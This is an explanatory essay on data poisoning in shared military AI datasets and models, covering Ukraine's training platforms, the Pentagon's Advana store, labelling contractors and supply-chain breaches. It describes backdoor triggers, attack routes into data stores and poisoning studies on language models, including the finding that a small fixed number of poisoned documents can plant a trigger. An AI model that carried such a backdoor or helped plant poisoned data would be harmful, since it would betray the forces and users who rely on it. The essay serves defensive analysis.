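# Data poisoning and shared defence AI: central data stores, distributed sharing and compromised models

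## How defence AI uses shared data and models, and what poisoning does to them

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the right answers, adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters), and repeats this until the output is close enough to those answers. An attacker who controls some of the examples therefore has some control over how the model behaves.

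Armed forces use such models to find vehicles and aircraft in drone video, to sort intelligence and, increasingly, to steer weapons. Good military examples are scarce, so forces share them between services, with contractors and with allies. They share finished models in much the same way. A flaw that someone plants in a shared dataset can then end up in systems whose owners have never heard of the dataset.

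### An aircraft detector, from camera to field

A hypothetical detector takes in a frame of drone video, draws a box around every aircraft and labels each one as an attack drone, reconnaissance drone, helicopter or friendly aircraft. Its stages have real counterparts, and the closest counterpart to the whole system is in Ukraine. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a secure platform on which Ukrainian companies train models to spot and intercept hostile drones. The platform holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia uses against Ukraine.

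Service members gather the Brave1 images during operations. A second Ukrainian platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, the army's battle-management system, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The enemy influences the data even at this stage, because the cameras film its aircraft. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy study from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that an adversary can change its own behaviour so that the data is wrong from the moment of collection, which requires no hacking.

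Next, someone has to label each aircraft in the images with a box and a class name. The detector learns what counts as an aircraft only from these labels. Labelling by hand takes so long that governments contract it out. The main buyer in the United States is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery and runs Maven, a programme that automatically finds objects in it. NGA (2024) set a ceiling of $708 million, over up to seven years, on a single labelling contract. The young firm Enabled Intelligence won it in September 2025, as Washington Technology reported in *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* names BAE Systems and Vantor among the firm's partners. Enabled Intelligence is also due to use half a million hours of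 drone footage from Ukraine, according to Hale (2026) in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. A labelling firm can therefore be a shared dependency, meaning that several systems rely on it and its compromise can affect them all.

Enabled Intelligence specialises in labelling for classified systems, but earlier arrangements were looser. The Intercept (2019) found that in 2017 Google, then a Maven contractor, sent satellite images to a crowd-work company whose online workers drew the labels without knowing that the customer was Google or the military. The crowd-work company had many users in Russia and Venezuela. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) describes similar secrecy in speech and text work at Appen, a data company with $17 million of US military contracts between 2005 and 2020. Neither investigation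 alleges sabotage, and workers who do not know what a task is for can hardly target it with poisoned data. But the final buyer in such a chain will struggle to find out who produced any given label.

The labelled frames go into a store, where engineers clean them, remove duplicates and convert them to a common format. One such store is Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine's defence ministry launched with several partners on software from the US company Palantir. These steps are a partial safeguard against poisoning, but *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, notes that they can also remove the small irregularities that would have revealed tampering.

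More than 100 Ukrainian companies train models on the Brave1 store, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes three ways a company can end up with a compromised model. The company may train from scratch on data that others collected, start from a model that others trained, or give its own clean data to an outside firm to do the training. In the third case, the outside firm controls everything except the final acceptance test.

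Developers usually save work by starting from someone else's model. A maker of interceptor drones with an unusual thermal camera would take an existing aircraft detector and fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of the maker's own images. In the version that Cinà and colleagues describe, the model has two parts. A feature extractor φ turns an image x into a list of numbers that describe it, and a classifier f turns those numbers into an answer, so the output is f(φ(x)). Fine-tuning changes f but not φ (other kinds of fine-tuning change both), so the drone maker's model inherits any flaw in φ even if the maker inspects every one of its own images.

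Finally, an integrator loads the model onto drones or into a command system, and troops use it. The crew that launches a drone has met none of the people who filmed, labelled or stored the data or trained the model. A trained model is a file, and the Belfer Center warns that an intruder can swap it for a poisoned one anywhere along the distribution route, even if the training was clean. The Ukrainian models show what is at stake. One trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month inside DELTA. Others guide a drone through the last stretch of an attack after an operator has picked the target, or search an assigned area and find the target without an operator.

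### What a poisoner wants

Cinà and colleagues treat poisoning as one optimisation problem wrapped around another. Write D for the clean examples and D_p for the attacker's. The victim trains on both together and arrives at the parameters

$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p,\ \theta)$$

where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answers depart from the labels. The attacker never touches θ. The attacker picks D_p, knowing that the victim will then run this minimisation, so that the θ* which comes out also serves a purpose of the attacker's own. Everything turns on what that purpose is, and the literature sorts the possibilities into three.

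In *general degradation*, the attacker wants the model to make as many errors as possible on unaltered images. A detector might miss aircraft and draw boxes around clouds. This is the crudest aim and probably the least harmful to the defender, because any proper test reveals the errors. The defender still has to retrain the model, though, and if the attacker's real goal was to make operators distrust the system and switch it off, the attack can still succeed after it is discovered.

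*Failure on chosen targets.* The detector works normally except on inputs that the attacker selected. Strictly, these inputs are particular images. Cinà and colleagues observe that the attacker must know the images in advance and that the attack should not carry over to others of the same class. This makes an aircraft detector hard to attack, since nobody can predict the exact frame a moving camera will capture. What Hershkovitz calls subpopulation poisoning is likely to matter more to armed forces. In this variant, the attacker degrades performance on one slice of the data, such as one type of drone, without affecting the overall score. Testers would detect this by scoring each type separately, provided that they had held back enough clean images of the affected type.

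A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its input. The attacker adds training examples that carry both the trigger and a false label, so the model learns to associate the two. It might then classify any aircraft with a certain wing marking as friendly, even a hostile one. Tests on clean images don't reveal the backdoor because none of those images carries the marking. Hershkovitz classes backdoors as targeted attacks, while Cinà and colleagues treat them as a separate category. The separate category seems more useful here because an attacker with a backdoor can paint the trigger onto an aircraft, whereas in other targeted attacks the attacker must foresee what the camera will see.

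Model poisoning has the same three aims as data poisoning but alters the model's parameters directly, for instance in a pretrained model or in the updates that partners send during joint training.

Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", which is fair for open, civilian systems. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive statements. Cinà and colleagues also mention extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. But none of the four cases Hershkovitz opens with comes from a military system, and one of them, on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, is a research study. Concern about the aircraft detector rests on laboratory results and on reasoning about how forces handle data, not on a known incident.

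### Deception, theft and honest error

People often run poisoning together with three other troubles that call for different remedies.

The attack most similar to poisoning is deceiving a finished model, which the Belfer Center calls an input attack. The training was clean, but the adversary changes the model's input. In the Center's standard example, a few pieces of tape make a stop sign register as a green light. The Allies did something similar before D-Day, when they used inflatable tanks to fool German photo analysts. An input attack exploits weaknesses that the model already has, whereas poisoning creates them beforehand. A backdoor requires both altered training data and, later, a trigger on the aircraft.

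Theft does a different kind of harm from poisoning. If a spy copies the aircraft images, the store loses secrecy because the enemy knows what the detector's makers had to work with, but every detector built on the images works as before. Someone who alters the images in place damages the store's integrity instead, and the detectors are then wrong even if nothing has leaked.

Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, lists the protections around Avengers Labs as British firms prepare to use it. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, and the firms work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download the dataset. The ministry also turns away companies whose owners or managers have ties to Russia. These measures are sensible, but they serve almost entirely to control who reads the data. They would do nothing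 about a false label that was already in the dataset before British firms gained access. Vetting does also help protect the data's integrity, since it keeps hostile firms away from a platform they might try to tamper with.

The two losses do feed each other. With a stolen dataset an adversary can work out which input attacks will succeed, as the Belfer Center notes. It can also rehearse a poisoning: Cinà and colleagues describe attackers who train a stand-in model on similar data, develop the poison against that, and then use it on the real target. (Some confusion comes from the word itself. Specialists call a stealthy attack an "integrity" attack and general degradation an "availability" attack. The training data has lost its integrity in both.)

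Poisoning is intentional by definition, so a labeller who mistakenly marks a glider as a drone has not poisoned the data. But the mistake affects training in the same way as a deliberate change, and the resulting fault may be identical. The Ukrainian ministry says that its system detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, which means it misses three in ten in normal operation, so one more missed aircraft does not prove sabotage. The pattern of labelling errors is not conclusive either. Random mistakes scatter, but errors that all pull one way can come from a badly written labelling guide as well as from a poisoner.

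### Why armed forces share data at all

Armed forces mostly cannot avoid these risks by keeping their data to themselves. A Belfer Center study explains that military work needs datasets that exist nowhere else and take a great deal of time and money to build, so there is strong pressure to use each one for as many systems as possible. The study argues that this reuse creates a single point of failure.

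Agreements made in 2026 support the economic case for sharing defence data. Only the people under attack by Shahed drones can photograph them in combat. The ministry's announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, says that the Ukrainian dataset is unavailable anywhere else and that private companies could hardly build one of comparable scale and quality. The ministry has an interest in promoting its data, but other governments' agreements suggest that they share its view. Germany made a data agreement with Ukraine in April, and Britain signed one on 24 August, as *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* reports (Antoniuk, 2026). In return, Britain offers the involvement of its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's statement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop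 battle winning technology*. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification, which are among the most sensitive uses.

Secrecy adds to the scarcity. A commercial developer who needs pictures of cars can buy them or collect them from the web. Much military imagery is classified, sits on separate networks and belongs to units that rarely share it. The UK government's *Data strategy for Defence* (2021) said that data lay in "internal or contractual silos" and reported a review of 100 defence systems in which only 25% had data that others could discover automatically. The strategy called for a move from "need to know" to "need to share". A common store would therefore appeal to forces even without AI, because they often hold useful data that their own colleagues cannot find.

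### Where the data can sit

Five arrangements come up repeatedly.

- A *data warehouse* is one repository whose administrators clean the data and fit it to a fixed structure before anyone uses it.
- A *data lake* is one repository that takes in raw material in its original form, such as video, sensor logs and text, and leaves the structuring to later users.
- A *federated catalogue* is a shared index. The data stays with its owners, and a user who finds something in the index fetches it from them on request.
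- A *data mesh* is a division of responsibility more than a piece of technology. Each unit that produces data looks after it and publishes it for others to use, under standards that all the units share.
- *Federated learning* trains one model by combining updates that each participant computes on its own data, so that the data never moves.

A warehouse and a lake are central stores, meaning single repositories under one administration that hold the data many systems train on. The other arrangements are forms of distributed sharing, in which each owner keeps its data and gives others controlled access or results. Some projects can be either, depending on the participant's point of view, so an argument about "centralised" military data can go wrong if it doesn't specify which point of view it takes. Avengers Labs is a central store for the Ukrainian units whose footage flows into it, but it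 is distributed sharing for a British company that logs in from outside and takes home a trained model without any images, because Ukraine has kept its data.

Partners who want to share must therefore decide where the data should sit and who should control it. They must also decide what they can safely pass on, which could be raw images, labels, access to a platform, model updates or a finished detector. Making one decision well does not settle the other, because an air force can keep every image secret and at home and still export a detector with a backdoor in it.

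## Why one central data store is worth attacking

The objection to pooling military data goes back at least to 2019, when Marcus Comiter argued in the Belfer Center study that an enemy could reach a whole family of AI systems through one dataset. Comiter doesn't lay the argument out in steps, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

- Many military systems depend on a few datasets, because the data costs so much to collect and prepare.
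- An attacker can alter one of those datasets.
- A small alteration is enough.
- Nobody notices it before the models go into use.
- So one compromise reaches every system trained on that dataset.

Comiter states the conclusion a little more weakly, saying that every application built on the data would be "potentially compromised". This caution is right because two companies can train on different parts of the same store, and one may happen to throw out the bad images while cleaning its data. Laboratory experiments have to settle whether a small alteration is enough. The other three premises concern how armed forces keep their data, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about that.

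### Which systems depend on the store

In 2019, dependence on shared data was mostly a forecast. Comiter cited a Pentagon statement that its AI work would rely on shared data and reusable tools. That dependence has since become real in Ukraine. More than 100 companies train on Brave1 Dataroom, so a flaw in its Shahed images could end up in many different interceptors.

A US defence law for fiscal year 2018 required the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, to build a common data repository. The result was Advana (short for Advancing Analytics). By May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes, or 65.7 million gigabytes, according to the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). The data came from 437 source systems in at least 55 military and federal organisations.

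On 9 January 2026 the deputy secretary split Advana into three programmes, as set out in the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). The War Data Platform took over the core layer, which is to give AI agents and other applications across the department standardised access to data. Advana for Financial Management kept the accounts, and a third team, WDP Application Services, had to sort out everything else that people had built on Advana over six years. The platform had become a "victim of its own success", a phrase from Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The office in charge became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to a department announcement carried by Newsroom America.

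When the department broke up Advana, it divided the management and the applications but made the data layer bigger. *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the platform merges data from previously fragmented military and commercial sources into "a single core integration layer". In a second order of the same date, its new AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told the services to maintain federated catalogues of their data, system interfaces and access mechanisms at every level of classification, and to hand over the current versions within 30 days. It also ordered every component to comply with the "DoD Data Decrees", a set of rules for opening up data to AI. The Pentagon is therefore building a central store and a federated catalogue at the same time.

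It is harder to say how many AI models depend on all this. The figure of 437 covers the systems that feed Advana, not the ones that learn from it. The Department of War Inspector General found only limited examples of senior leaders who routinely used its non-financial data. Advana's main subjects are finance, logistics and readiness, so a poisoner there would be more likely to distort a forecast of munitions stocks than to make a detector miss aircraft. That may change, since the January memo mentions expanding the platform for "warfighting and intelligence missions". For now, the dependence that Comiter predicted is well established for Ukraine's combat footage but only partly established for the Pentagon.

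### Five ways in

An attacker can hack into a store to plant false data, but can also get it in without hacking, through an insider, a labelling contractor or a partner's feed, or by staging something for the sensors to record.

An intruder with stolen credentials can swap or relabel images that were correct when they arrived. Comiter points out that collecting the data privately and verifying it does not protect against this. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts a public hub for AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into some of its internal datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets.

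*Insiders.* Advana had 29 privileged users who could change the settings of its connections or affect how it processed incoming data. The Department of War Inspector General examined their access forms and found that 26 did not support that level of access. Twenty-three lacked a required signature. Fourteen belonged to contractors whose access dates had run out, in one case as early as May 2019, and the auditors warned that such users could manipulate data. The department replied that the forms were four years old and the process had since changed. It also objected that the number of people who can manage Advana's connections is "in the low 10,000", too many to review one by one. The auditors answered that they had meant only the 29 with security powers. The larger number is still a concern, because data enters the store through those connections.

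Labelling contractors can poison a central data store without having access to it, because any false labels arrive with the data they deliver. Comiter noted that AI, unlike the nuclear field, has no established practices for overseeing sensitive work of this sort.

A compromised partner with a legitimate connection can unknowingly pass on poisoned data. Agreements between the two sides are supposed to set out who is responsible for the data's accuracy. Advana connected 78 of its 387 non-financial source systems without such an agreement. The department declined to sign the missing ones. It wants fewer agreements, and a policy as close as possible to opening data to any authorised user for any authorised purpose.

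An enemy can also stage activity for the defenders to record. For example, it might repeatedly fly attack drones disguised as a harmless type along a route that the defenders film. The camera works properly, the file is genuine, and the labeller marks the drones as harmless in good faith. To do this, the enemy has to know something about how the defenders collect data, and it has to use real aircraft. Comiter thinks that forces which gather everything they can are the most exposed, because they assume that whatever they record is true.

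Splitting the store into ten would affect these routes very differently.

| Route | Effect of ten separate stores |
|---|---|
| Intrusion | The attacker has to break in ten times, or fewer if the stores run the same vulnerable software |
| Insider | Each administrator reaches a tenth of the data, but ten stores need more administrators |
| Labelling contractor | None, if the ten owners hire the same firm |
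| Partner feed | The damage stays in one store, unless several owners take the same feed |
| Staged activity | Very little, if all the sensors watch the same enemy |

Separation mostly hinders attackers who have to get inside the store. It does much less to stop the people who supply its data, or an enemy who controls what there is to film. Forces share data because it is scarce, and the same scarcity makes the exceptions in the table likely. There is one front line to film, and few firms have the clearances to label the footage.

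### A breach at a common supplier

A civilian case from 2026 shows how a shared supplier can expose separate organisations to the same attack. Mercor is a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data, and its customers at the time included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code to steal login credentials in LiteLLM, an open-source library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. A machine-written summary, the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), puts the total at over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines.

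The tampering with LiteLLM and a breach at Mercor are certain. Someone very likely stole data from Mercor, because an extortion gang called Lapsus$ published samples that seemed to include internal messages and videos of contractors at work. The amount is only the gang's claim, and reports of that claim differ. Nolan gives up to four terabytes, while The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* gives hundreds of gigabytes. In April it was still unconfirmed whether the stolen data included the datasets of Mercor's customers, and Mercor did not answer questions about the gang's claims.

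None of these reports alleges tampering with training data, but that does not show the data was intact. If the stolen credentials allowed writing as well as reading, an intruder could have changed records, and outsiders have no way to check. The case is useful as evidence about access but is very weak evidence for data poisoning.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor in response to the loss of secrecy, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026). By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were still customers, and Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, double its previous one, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

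These AI developers are rivals that guard their data from one another, but they all bought from Mercor, which used the same free library as thousands of others. Ten military data stores that hired the same labelling firm would be exposed in the same way.

### What a thief can do with the data

The second part of Comiter's case is that an attacker can use stolen data to prepare input attacks without altering the dataset. The thief trains a "copy model", as the Belfer Center study calls it, and privately tests changes to an aircraft's appearance on it until one works. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same weaknesses, so what fools the copy will often fool the original. The method also works against every other system trained on the dataset, which makes a widely used store a more valuable target for spies as well as saboteurs.

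An attacker can also get a copy without stealing it. Comiter lists several ways, including assembling a similar dataset and learning from the answers of a model that is open to outside users. In war, it is simpler to pick up a crashed drone with the model on board, and Comiter expected such captures to be routine. Russia also has plenty of Shaheds to photograph, but it lacks the view through Ukrainian cameras. A stolen dataset would provide that view and show which angles, distances and weather conditions are rare in the Ukrainian models' training data. It would help against every model already trained on it and those trained on it next year, while a captured drone exposes only one model.

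Splitting the store helps more directly against theft than against poisoning, since a thief who breaks into one of ten equal stores gets only a tenth of the data. Once data is stolen, engineers can't take it back, whereas they can delete any poisoned images they find and retrain the model.

### What hashes, signatures and logs miss

Comiter doubts that anyone would notice such an attack, partly because an intruder who only reads the data may set off no alarm, and partly because an enemy with a working backdoor would save it for an important moment. Defenders can watch for intrusions into the store or for odd behaviour in the models, but a backdoor causes none until it is used.

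The recent record on intrusions is somewhat better than Comiter feared. Nolan reports that someone identified and removed the malicious code in LiteLLM within hours, and Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion the same week it detected it. However, this record includes only intrusions that were detected.

In May 2025, the US agencies NSA and CISA and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published the main official advice on protecting the data itself, partly for defence contractors and owners of national security systems (NSA, CISA and partner agencies, 2025). They advise organisations to check a dataset as far as possible for false or malicious material before taking it in, and then to sign it digitally. Anyone who later changes the data should sign the change. The agencies also want changes recorded in a ledger that people can add to but not delete from, so that nobody can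 rewrite the history unseen. Engineers should verify the database's certificate at every training run, and if the check fails, they should stop and audit the whole database. Buyers should consider asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material.

Much of this relies on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel of an image produces a different code. Hashes work well against some real attacks. Many public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have let them lapse. Anyone who buys those domains can change the pictures. The agencies estimate that it often costs about $1,000 to control enough of a dataset to poison it, and in one case as little as $60. If the compiler of the list recorded a hash of each original picture, checking the hashes reveals the swap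 immediately.

But a hash can only show that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. If a labeller marks a hostile drone as friendly on Monday and the store computes its hashes on Tuesday, the false label will match its hash. Signatures identify the person who approved a change, but a bribed labeller has a valid key. An access log would show that the labeller opened 400 images and saved 400 labels, as it would for an honest labeller. Staged flights pass all these checks, because the file is authentic and everyone who handled it had permission to. The agencies concede part of this when they note that content credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits, do not by themselves show whether the content is true.

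The premise that nobody notices is therefore weak when an attacker breaks into a store that follows the advice and changes files. It is much stronger when false data arrives by the normal route, where the only real obstacle is inspection before intake. The agencies give little detail on how to inspect data beyond "as much as possible". Inspecting a million frames of thermal video would mean paying a second group of people to relabel a good part of them.

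### Can one store be better guarded?

Comiter also gives the best reply to the case against central stores, in a passage about commercial AI in the Belfer Center study. If every company builds its own system, an attack on one is less likely to work on the others, and the theft of one dataset does limited harm. But the companies can't pool their money and expertise for defence. If they all use a system from one specialist, the specialist may be able to protect it far better than any of them could alone. Comiter calls the resulting sameness a "monoculture", in which one successful attack hits everybody. When Comiter wrote, carmakers working on self-driving vehicles were mostly building their own systems, while companies that filter images for illegal content had begun to share.

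Advana offers a rare chance to see whether a large central store gets better protection. The Department of War Inspector General tested 20 security controls on Advana's connections and judged 15 effective. The five failures were in managing accounts, making agreements with connected systems, checking incoming data, handling errors, and retaining information. Advana had no platform-wide checks on whether non-financial data arrived complete and accurate. The department said the systems that send the data were responsible for this, and users of the three systems the auditors examined closely had written their own checks. Of the auditors' 12 recommendations, 10 remained unresolved when the report came out in May 2026.

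Officials partly blamed staff shortages and turnover. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) quotes figures of 80% for the reduction in contracted staff and nearly 60% for turnover. People who argue for central stores rarely mention that when one team guards all the data, a single round of budget cuts weakens protection for all of it.

The auditors wanted to know whether data arrived intact and did not look for sabotage, so the audit is not evidence that anyone poisoned Advana or that doing so would be easy. Fixing everything on their list would also do little to stop a poisoner, because the missing checks cover things like whether an entry has the right length, the right format and an acceptable value. A false entry that labels a hostile aircraft "friendly" could pass all of these checks.

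On the financial side of the same platform, the office did run validation checks, and outside accountants audit the connections every year. In September 2026 those financial controls got a clean opinion from an outside audit, according to a department announcement carried by Newsroom America. The department has promised clean accounts by 2028, and according to Vincent its whole strategy for getting there depends on the platform. The Pentagon was therefore able to guard a store of this size properly where it faced an outside audit and a deadline, but it was much slower about the rest. No outside body appears to audit military training data in the same way.

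### Ten stores or one

Some invented numbers help to show what is at stake. Suppose that ten systems each train on their own store, that each store has a 10% chance of compromise, and that a compromised store means a compromised system. Alternatively, all ten systems train on one store, which is better guarded and has a 2% chance of compromise. The average losses are

$$10 \times 0.10 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$$

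so the central store looks five times better. The picture changes if one asks how likely a big loss is. The column for the separate stores assumes that each one falls or survives independently of the rest.

| | Ten stores at 10% | One store at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of systems lost | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 65% | 2% |
| Chance of losing at least three | 7% | 2% |
| Chance of losing at least four | 1.3% | 2% |
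| Chance of losing all ten | one in ten billion | 2% |

The better arrangement changes between three losses and four. A force that could cope with losing three systems but not four should prefer the separate stores, though by a smaller margin than the last row suggests. Harm may also grow faster than the number of systems lost. If losing two systems is four times as bad as losing one, and losing ten is a hundred times as bad, the expected harm is nearly equal, at 1.9 for the separate stores and 2.0 for the central one. That assumption doesn't seem excessive for air defence, because other detectors may still catch a drone if one fails, but nothing is left to catch it if they all fail together.

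All of this assumes that the attacker's effort stays fixed, but an attacker who can reach ten systems by breaking into one place will try harder to break in. On average losses alone, the central store stops being better when its chance of compromise rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, the same as for each small store.

It is less comfortable if the percentages describe a single serious attempt. An attacker with the resources for ten attempts could make one on each small store and would compromise one system on average. Against the central store, ten independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

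$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

which means an average loss of 1.8 systems. The same total effort now does nearly twice the damage. The two arrangements are about level after five attempts, and from the sixth onwards the central store is worse. To hold its own against all ten, it would have to keep the chance of success per attempt down to about 1%, so it must be roughly ten times as hard to break into as a small store. Five times is not enough.

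Real attempts are not independent. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, and a defence that stops the first attempt may well stop the next nine for the same reason. But attackers also learn from failure. The ten-attempt figure is best read as a warning that a central store's security has to improve by about as much as the store's value to attackers has grown.

Whether anyone would make that sixth attempt depends on the attacker. A criminal gang would probably move on to an easier victim, but a state at war might not. In *The Data Is the Target*, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) argue that the rise of AI analysis creates an opportunity to use data corruption as a military strategy. They point out that the United States has used its Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support military decisions.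 The more an army relies on such systems, the more its enemy stands to gain from corrupting their data, and the more attempts the enemy can justify.

One in ten billion is the least believable number in the calculation, because it holds only if the ten stores have nothing in common. The Mercor case shows how much separate organisations can have in common without thinking about it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone compromises a labelling firm or software library that all ten stores use, and that this would ruin all ten. The separate stores then have at least the same 2% chance of total loss as the central one. If each store's individual risk is still 10%, they also still lose one system on average, which is more than the average loss with a central store. A force that wants the benefit of separation has to pay for different contractors and software as well as for ten stores.

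The 2% estimate of the central store's chance of losing everything is probably too high, for a different reason. It assumes that anyone who gets in can poison the data for all ten systems. The Pentagon told the Department of War Inspector General that Advana sorts its data into more than 2,000 categories, each with its own stewards who decide which users may see it. If a compromise stays within one category, only the systems that train on that category are at risk, and one security team can still watch over the whole store. Such compartments provide much of the protection of separate stores at lower cost, but they don't stop a platform administrator whose account reaches all of them.

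## How much poisoned data is enough

Comiter's argument also assumes that a small alteration to the dataset is enough, but "small" could refer to the share of examples that are poisoned or to their number. If an attack needs poisoned examples to make up a certain share of the dataset, every clean image that another partner adds weakens it, and pooling data is itself a defence. But if the attack needs only a certain number of poisoned examples, however many clean ones surround them, the extra images give no protection and pooling only increases the number of systems the attack reaches.

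### Sixty dollars' worth of images

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, and they mostly assumed that an attacker could get the poison into the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, using public image collections that list only the images' web addresses. They found that for $60 a year in domain fees, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures. The $60 figure in the official advice on data security comes from this work.

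An attack can work when only 0.00025% of the training data is poisoned. Researchers swapped 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model then misclassified a picture they had chosen in advance. When they tried to make a safety filter reject a chosen picture as indecent, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both tests targeted pictures the researchers already had, so they are weak evidence that an attack would work on pictures of an aircraft nobody has filmed yet.

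Carlini and colleagues also bought some of the lapsed domains, logged the visitors, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had tried. After they warned the owners, six collections began to publish hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. However, a strict check also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize and re-encode them. One collection from 2018 had 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Three collections that appeared after the warning had no hashes.

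### The 250-document study

In October 2025 a much larger experiment cast doubt on measuring poisoned data as a percentage of training data. It came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters.

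A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of computing power, so the smallest was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

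The backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the phrase. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

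Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for random text. An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the output was visibly garbled.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, and by the end of training the rise was above 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, a difference of more than twentyfold. A chart that Anthropic published with its own account of the study shows that, with 250 documents, the attack took effect last in the smallest model and produced the smallest rise there, the opposite of what would be expected if the share of poisoned text decided the outcome.

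Models of the same size trained on half or twice the data still learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents. This is evidence against the possibility that a dilution effect was hidden by the growth in model size, since bigger models learn more from each example. The fine-tuning experiments are more convincing. Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80%. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters, mattered more than the hundredfold change in clean data. The number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to 90 across the settings they tried.

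Souly and colleagues say they did not establish whether such backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a finished product. They tested only a few simple behaviours, and a harder one, such as taking a malicious action in a particular situation, may need more examples. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters. It also points out that getting any poisoned documents into the dataset is harder for attackers than supplying enough of them, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could always make that page longer.

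### When 250 is not enough

Later work supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but not the figure of 250. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model 161 times to carry out a hidden command when a trigger was present, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but one usually did with about 1,000 or more. The researchers found no steady trend when they sorted the runs by the poisoned share of the data. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, and four runs with identical amounts of data had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

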